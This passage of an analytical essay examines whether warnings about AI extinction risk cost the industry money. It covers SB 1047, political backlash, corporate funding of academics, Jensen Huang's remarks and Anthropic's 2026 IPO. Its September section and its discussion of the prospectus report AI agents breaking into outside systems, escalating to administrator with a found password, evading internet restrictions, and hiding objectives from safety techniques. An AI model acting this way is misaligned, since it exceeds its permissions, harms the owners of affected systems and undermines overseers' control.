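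By 2026 the field's leaders were saying it had too few grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that very few advisers can vet the projects. The piece is a recruitment pitch for Coefficient's AI teams, so it may overstate the opportunity.

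### The political reaction

People who warned about AI lost several political fights in 2024 and 2025. The first big one was over California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would have required companies that spend more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it.

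Google, Meta, OpenAI and many venture capitalists opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and push talented people and companies out of California, even though its chief executive had signed the extinction statement. After several amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Critics said that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, stood to profit from the bill because he had co-founded an AI safety company, and he gave up his stake in the company. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, also by Wiener, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

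The federal government became much more hostile to warnings about AI risk after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The center kept its work on cyberattacks and biological weapons. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said in August that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. In October he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors.

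Technology investors also started paying to influence elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. Adjusted for inflation, that is about 30 times the 1997 budget of the Global Climate Coalition. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill for the most advanced AI models. Meta set up its own political funds.

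### Would the backlash have come anyway?

Much of this spending would probably have happened without the extinction warnings. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a fund through which cryptocurrency companies and investors spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. Andreessen Horowitz was a major donor to both. Nobody had claimed that cryptocurrency would cause human extinction, so the prospect of regulation was evidently enough to provoke this kind of spending.

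Companies also fought AI laws that had nothing to do with extinction. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against AI systems that discriminate in decisions about jobs, housing and loans. Legislators postponed it after heavy lobbying, and Trump criticized it in a December 2025 order against state AI laws. The Trump administration was also undoing many of President Biden's policies, and Biden's administration had created the American safety institute. Britain's institute dropped "Safety" from its name four months before the American one did, but the British government later promised it funding until 2030.

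But the warnings affected who got attacked. SB 1047, a bill about catastrophes, might not have existed without the people behind the 2023 statement. Sacks attacked Anthropic partly because its leaders kept talking about danger, while companies that had said less about it drew less criticism. The backlash also had limits. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI rules from a budget bill.

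Politicians mostly punished the people who warned them about AI and kept supporting the industry, whereas according to the funding argument, frightened politicians will punish the field. This is closer to what happened to Stanton Glantz, whose grant tobacco companies tried to stop, than to the European freeze on genetically modified crops. Companies also gained more of a voice in the debate. Stanford HAI reports that industry's share of witnesses at hearings on AI rose from 13% in 2017 to 37% in 2025, while the academic share fell to 15%.

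### Company money in universities

Glantz's opponents needed help from Congress because they didn't control his grant, but technology companies pay many AI researchers directly. In December 2020 Google forced out Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Google said she had resigned. University researchers have more protection, but they may still depend on a technology company for their next grant.

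Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared this funding with the tobacco industry's. They listed the tenure-track research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, then searched their websites and résumés for awards or grants from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also recorded whether a company had funded any of a professor's graduate or postdoctoral training, or had ever employed the professor, even as an intern.

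| Professors with enough public information | Direct funding from the companies | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Another 16 professors with ethics papers had published too little about their funding to be classified. The 58% would fall to 39% if none of them had received company grants and rise to 71% if all of them had.

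These ties were very common, but the numbers don't show that companies were singling out ethics researchers. Among professors who worked on AI of any kind, 48 of 83 (also 58%) had direct funding. Companies that fund AI researchers in general will end up funding most of those who write about ethics.

More seriously, Abdalla and Abdalla don't test whether funded professors reach different conclusions, which Barnes and Bero were able to do for reviews of passive smoking. Their case for bias therefore rests mostly on examples, such as internal documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone".

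They are open about most of the weaknesses. They don't claim that the companies intend to manipulate anyone, they accept that four elite departments can't represent all of academia, and they note that people generally think technology companies have done more good than harm. They also admit they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because earlier readers hadn't taken the conflict of interest seriously. The comparison may be good teaching, but it could also lead readers to assume the companies are guilty of something the data can't show. The study is best read as evidence that many researchers have a financial reason to be careful about what they say.

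### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

Some critics worry about nearly the opposite, that dramatic warnings draw attention and money away from harms AI is already causing. The editors of *Nature* made this complaint in a June 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. They called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and wanted people to discuss present dangers instead.

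*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested how news about AI affects individuals' views of it. Its three online experiments involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read the headlines and opening paragraphs of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing certain outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how much they would matter, depending on the experiment.

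The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause present harms didn't fall and, if anything, rose by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase could easily be chance. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

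One result points the other way. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi were testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so three or four would pass the usual threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The result was borderline after they corrected for this, and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, didn't reproduce it.

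Extinction stories don't seem to make individuals stop caring about present harms. This is weaker evidence about budgets, because a person can worry about two things at once, while an agency with £60 million has to choose what to fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and to regulators' attention. Britain offers at least one suggestive case. When it renamed its institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would concentrate on serious security risks and would not focus on bias or free speech. But ministers might have done that to please the new American administration rather than because of anything Hinton or Bengio had said.

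Extinction warnings may also be less powerful than their critics or supporters assume. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such messages haven't produced lasting public mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Several of the researchers work for advocacy and campaign organizations, so they have experience in persuasion and an interest in promoting their approach. If they are right, the public is more likely to demand costly rules for AI over lost jobs than over extinction risk.

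## AI in 2026: warnings, incidents and record investment

The best-known current form of the funding argument is the claim by Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, in January 2026 that pessimism scares away the investments that would make AI safer. Ten months later Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, in the largest initial public offering in history. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The sale seems to contradict Huang's claim, though it doesn't settle the question, because investors and voters were also reacting to other events that year. AI systems broke into real computers, and candidates for Congress campaigned against data centers.

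### Huang's complaints, January to September

Huang aimed his January remarks at other executives. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* quotes him asking why they were urging governments to "create regulations to suffocate startups". He also called their intentions "deeply conflicted", according to TechSpot. Gizmodo objected that he never explained how investing more in AI infrastructure makes anyone safer.

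The effect on safety depends on how the money would have been spent. Suppose warnings scared away $10 billion, and AI companies would have spent 2% of it on safety research. Safety research would lose $200 million, about a fifth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. If warnings are responsible for even a modest part of such giving, they could leave safety research with more money overall.

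In March an interviewer asked Huang how Anthropic could have better handled a contract dispute with the Pentagon. "Warning is good, scaring is less good," he replied, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). This milder complaint is about tone, but the advice is hard to follow, because an honest statement that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone is frightening even when said calmly.

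By May, Huang was worried about workers as well as money. Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*, reports his fear that predictions of mass unemployment would put graduates off software engineering just as the United States needed more engineers. The article's evidence is hiring data, which show that demand for software engineers was rising but not that students were staying away. Ma also mentions that investors had sold shares in software companies because they expected customers to build their own programs with AI. Belief in AI's power did drive money away in that case, but from an industry that competes with AI.

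In January Huang had said that alarm was driving money away. On September 10 he made almost the opposite complaint, telling a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking about cybersecurity because companies were about to launch security products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Both could be true, since a frightened bank might buy an AI security system while a frightened pension fund avoids AI shares. So nobody can tell from the fear alone whether total spending on AI will go up or down.

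Huang had a lot to gain from AI spending, since Nvidia invests in some of the companies that buy its chips. He told the same conference that Nvidia got back a hundred times what it put in. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was promoting his own interests but also seemed to be a genuine optimist. Gordon thought Huang would be more credible if he addressed people's fears specifically.

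Huang resigned on November 11. Three days earlier, the board had announced an investigation after reports that he was the target of a foreign intelligence effort, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). The company gave no reason for his departure, and nothing suggests that it was connected to his views on AI risk.

### The charge that fear sells AI

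Like Huang, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described warnings about AI as a sales technique. He dismissed a competitor's warnings as "fear-based marketing", although he signed the 2023 extinction statement himself.

The most developed version of the charge is about regulation more than sales. Kayser-Bril (2026), who works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI companies have reversed the strategy of cigarette and nuclear companies, which played down danger. In his account, AI executives' talk of a future catastrophe makes present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies building the technology can control it. He points out that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction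 statement in September 2023 and praised voluntary rules for AI companies seconds later. She then pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

The timing is suggestive, and he doesn't claim that the executives planned this in secret. But the theory doesn't easily explain why Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which was a bill about catastrophes. If companies were using warnings of catastrophe to steer legislators away from rules that would hurt them, they should have been more favorable to that bill.

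Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes claims about AI, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who wanted to slow AI down accidentally helped the industry. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) He says they gave AI's makers "essentially free publicity" by insisting that it would soon change the world. He believes they also persuaded the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

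Musk helped pay for OpenAI's founding partly because he feared what Google might build, which fits this account. But Marcus gives no figures for how much investment the publicity brought in. He also writes that the companies grew rich on promises they hadn't kept. That is hard to believe of Anthropic, whose customers paid it about $17 billion between July and September 2026.

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker is sincere. He reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling something extremely powerful, and that a machine able to wipe out civilization would also be able to do routine work such as answering emails.

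His own research partly undercuts this. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. The commercials show AI organizing a book club or writing a child's fan letter, and the companies that paid for them evidently didn't think talk of extinction would appeal to the average viewer. Such talk could still impress investors, who want a technology that will change the economy, but we can't tell that from commercials.

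### The people who say they mean it

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone before the decade ends. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, according to Axios.

His behavior supports him. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, and Anthropic's shares began trading about ten weeks later. Someone who only wanted to promote the company would have had a strong reason to stay. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on British television the next day, according to Prospect magazine.

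But sincere people can be wrong, and Prospect complained that journalists assumed Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they build the technology. It quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who fears that rules designed around "a future fantasy" will neglect the AI that people already use. A sincere warning may still work as an advertisement, as Serazio says. What investors did after hearing the warnings is better evidence of whether warnings bring in money or drive it away.

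### September as a test

An unusual number of the warnings in September 2026 have exact dates, but real incidents happened around the same time. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during similar tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and read someone's personal information. So Huang was wrong to suggest that security companies had created the problem to sell a solution.

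| Date | What happened | Kind of news |
|---|---|---|
| September 8 | Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Warning |
| September 12 | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower development | Warning |
| September 20 | An OpenAI agent gets around internet restrictions during training | Incident |
| By September 25 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Response |
| September 28 | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra | Response |
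| September 29 | News breaks that OpenAI is seeking money at a value of about $1.4 trillion | Money |
| October 26 | Anthropic publishes its prospectus | Warning and money |
| November 11 | Huang resigns from Nvidia | Other |
| November 19 | Anthropic's shares begin trading | Money |

OpenAI paused training and shelved a model in late September, after its systems had misbehaved. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the agent that escaped its restrictions on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the shelved model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set.

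An investor who sold AI shares that week might have been reacting to Coxon, to the escaped agent or to the prospect that OpenAI would have fewer products to sell. Only a reaction to Coxon would support the funding argument. A fall in price therefore couldn't have proved Huang right, though a rise would at least limit how much damage the warnings could have done.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) that OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion. The $1.4 trillion target was 64% higher than the $852 billion at which investors had valued the company in March. The report came three weeks after Coxon's resignation and one day after the news about the shelved model.

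These were talks rather than a completed deal, and they may have begun before September. OpenAI might have raised more in a quieter month. But if it had expected the warnings to scare off investors, it would probably have waited or asked for less.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic is a better test, because it put its warnings in its prospectus, which investors read before buying. American companies that sell shares to the public must file a prospectus listing the risks to their business. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills counted about 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in the prospectus Meta filed when it went public.

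Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It admitted that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that this might make their safety harder to measure. It also doubted that insurers, perhaps even the whole industry combined, could cover the damage from a catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). General Electric had a similar worry about nuclear reactors in 1957, and Congress responded by capping the industry's liability. Anthropic had no such protection when it described the problem to shareholders.

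The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that a prospectus differs from a speech because executives can be legally liable for its contents. That makes the warnings harder to dismiss as marketing. But companies also list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. The unusual items on Anthropic's list are therefore better evidence of what its executives believe than the list's length.

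Anthropic also made a version of the funding argument in its IPO filing, telling investors that its public statements on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It mentioned investigations, licensing restrictions and visa problems for its staff. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* notes that the filing isn't evidence of any visa action. According to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), the company had no plans to change its behavior.

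Anthropic had already lost government business. In February, President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic objected to their use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk. In August a federal court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's label. Nolan reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

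This is the clearest case in 2026 of a safety position costing an AI company money. But the dispute was about a contract, and Anthropic could have lost the same business without mentioning extinction. The punishment also fell on one company while the Pentagon went on buying AI from OpenAI, whereas Huang had claimed that warnings would hurt the whole industry.

Anthropic also worried about damage to the whole industry, but from accidents. It told investors that a serious incident at any leading AI company could harm every AI company's reputation, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. American nuclear operators drew the same conclusion after Three Mile Island and set up a body to inspect one another.

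### What investors paid

AI companies were raising tens of billions of dollars before September. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company, raised $75 billion in its first share sale in June. That month Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI data centers, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

Anthropic's share sale looked less certain as it approached. In early October people were discussing a valuation of $2 trillion. On November 10 the company set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, which implied a valuation of roughly $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion, about a third lower. If the September warnings and the risks listed in the prospectus caused that drop of roughly $600 billion to $700 billion, Huang was right about their effect.

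There were other likely causes. AI shares had swung sharply in the weeks before the sale. *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a CBS News report reprinted by Ya Libnan, attributes the swings to heavy corporate borrowing to build data centers, investors' fears that Democrats would restrict AI after the November elections, and their shock at Huang's exit. Nvidia lost as much as 19% of its value, or more than $855 billion, within a week, and Anthropic chose its price range during that drop.

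The fear of new restrictions is harder to separate from the warnings, because politicians who want restrictions may have heard about the dangers from Coxon or Amodei. But the financial worries did not depend on warnings about extinction. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

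Demand was then higher than the company had planned for, so it raised the price to $83 and sold about 980 million shares instead of 825 million. The sale brought in $81.3 billion, a third more than 825 million shares would have raised at the middle of the first price range. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares. Many of these firms sell chips or computing services to the AI industry, so they had an interest in keeping a big customer well funded, as Huang had explained in September.

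*Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first trade on November 19 was at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. At that price the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion again. If Anthropic had sold all the shares in the offering at $111.50, it would have raised about $28 billion more.

| | SpaceX, June | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|
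| Raised in the main offering | $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Pages of risks in the prospectus | 38 of more than 250 | 93 of 335 |
| Offer price | $135 | $83 |
| First trade | $150 (up 11%) | $111.50 (up 34%) |

The company that warned investors at greater length raised more money, and its shares rose more on their first day of trading. The comparison is loose because SpaceX also launches rockets, and a large first-day rise can mean that the offer price was too low. Still, these figures show little sign that investors penalized candor.

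Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost customers over the warnings either. Its revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, after more than doubling from the first to the second. Few companies could keep up the earlier pace, and Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had underestimated how much computing it would need. Coxon resigned only three weeks before the third quarter ended, so any effect of the September warnings would mostly appear in later results.

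The share price is an imperfect measure of fear because Anthropic sold only about 7% of its existing shares, so it needed a fairly small group of willing buyers. The price could still have jumped if warnings had scared off most investors but not the enthusiasts. That enthusiasm may not last. The CBS report cites a study by the financial firm Truist of 32 of the largest share sales, in which more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year. A similar fall in 2027 could have many causes, and the $895 billion would be the first to check.

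### Data centers in the 2026 elections

American voters were much less enthusiastic about AI than Anthropic's investors were. In October, Serazio called AI "deeply unpopular", citing a June Pew Research Center survey.

Much of the opposition was to AI data centers. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* reports that, by CNN's count in August, candidates from both parties had spent more than $35 million on advertisements opposing data centers. Nearly 8% of their video ads mentioned the subject, up from 1% a year earlier.

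Ohio had one of the closest Senate races. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat, told supporters that data centers take land and water and push up electricity prices. He blamed the Republican senator, Jon Husted, for the state's more than 200 data centers. Ohio gave them $2.5 billion in tax breaks between 2017 and 2024, and Husted was lieutenant governor for much of that time. Husted's party warned in a private memo that data centers were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". In a *New York Times* poll, voters preferred Brown on the issue by 11 percentage points.

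James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, also wanted to end tax breaks for large data centers. He proposed letting towns refuse new data centers and requiring the new centers to recycle their cooling water.

None of these arguments depends on a belief that AI could kill everyone, so most of the case against data centers would be the same if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Voters can see the price of electricity on their monthly bills without a scientist pointing it out. Complaints about tax breaks also reflect resentment of rich companies.

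Fear for jobs is harder to classify. People can see employers replacing workers with software, but Amodei also warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Huang has complained about such predictions as often as about warnings of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues recommended talking about jobs because they thought it would move people more than talk of human extinction. If they are right, warnings may have turned some voters against AI, though mainly warnings about jobs rather than the extinction warnings that Coxon and Hinton are known for.

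Older surveys suggest that repeating the warnings has a limited effect on general opinion. In Pew's polls, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement came out between those surveys, but millions of people also first tried ChatGPT in those months, so the warnings may not have caused the rise. The warnings continued for two more years, but the share was 50% in 2025.

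A few people have reacted to talk of extinction with violence. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Abrams (2026) reports in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that the suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but to use less apocalyptic language. Violence like this is a serious possible effect of warnings, but it is different from the loss of money that the funding argument predicts.

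Opposition to data centers could cost AI companies money even if fear of extinction has little to do with it. Anthropic told investors that increasingly organized resistance might make it harder to get enough computing power, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. Residents near the Shoreham nuclear plant stopped a finished reactor from opening, and a town can similarly block a data center by refusing a permit. Unlike the plant's owner, though, AI companies can build elsewhere, because data centers can serve customers from another state or country. Local refusals would then move some investment, as when BASF moved its crop research to North Carolina, and would reduce the total only if enough places refused.
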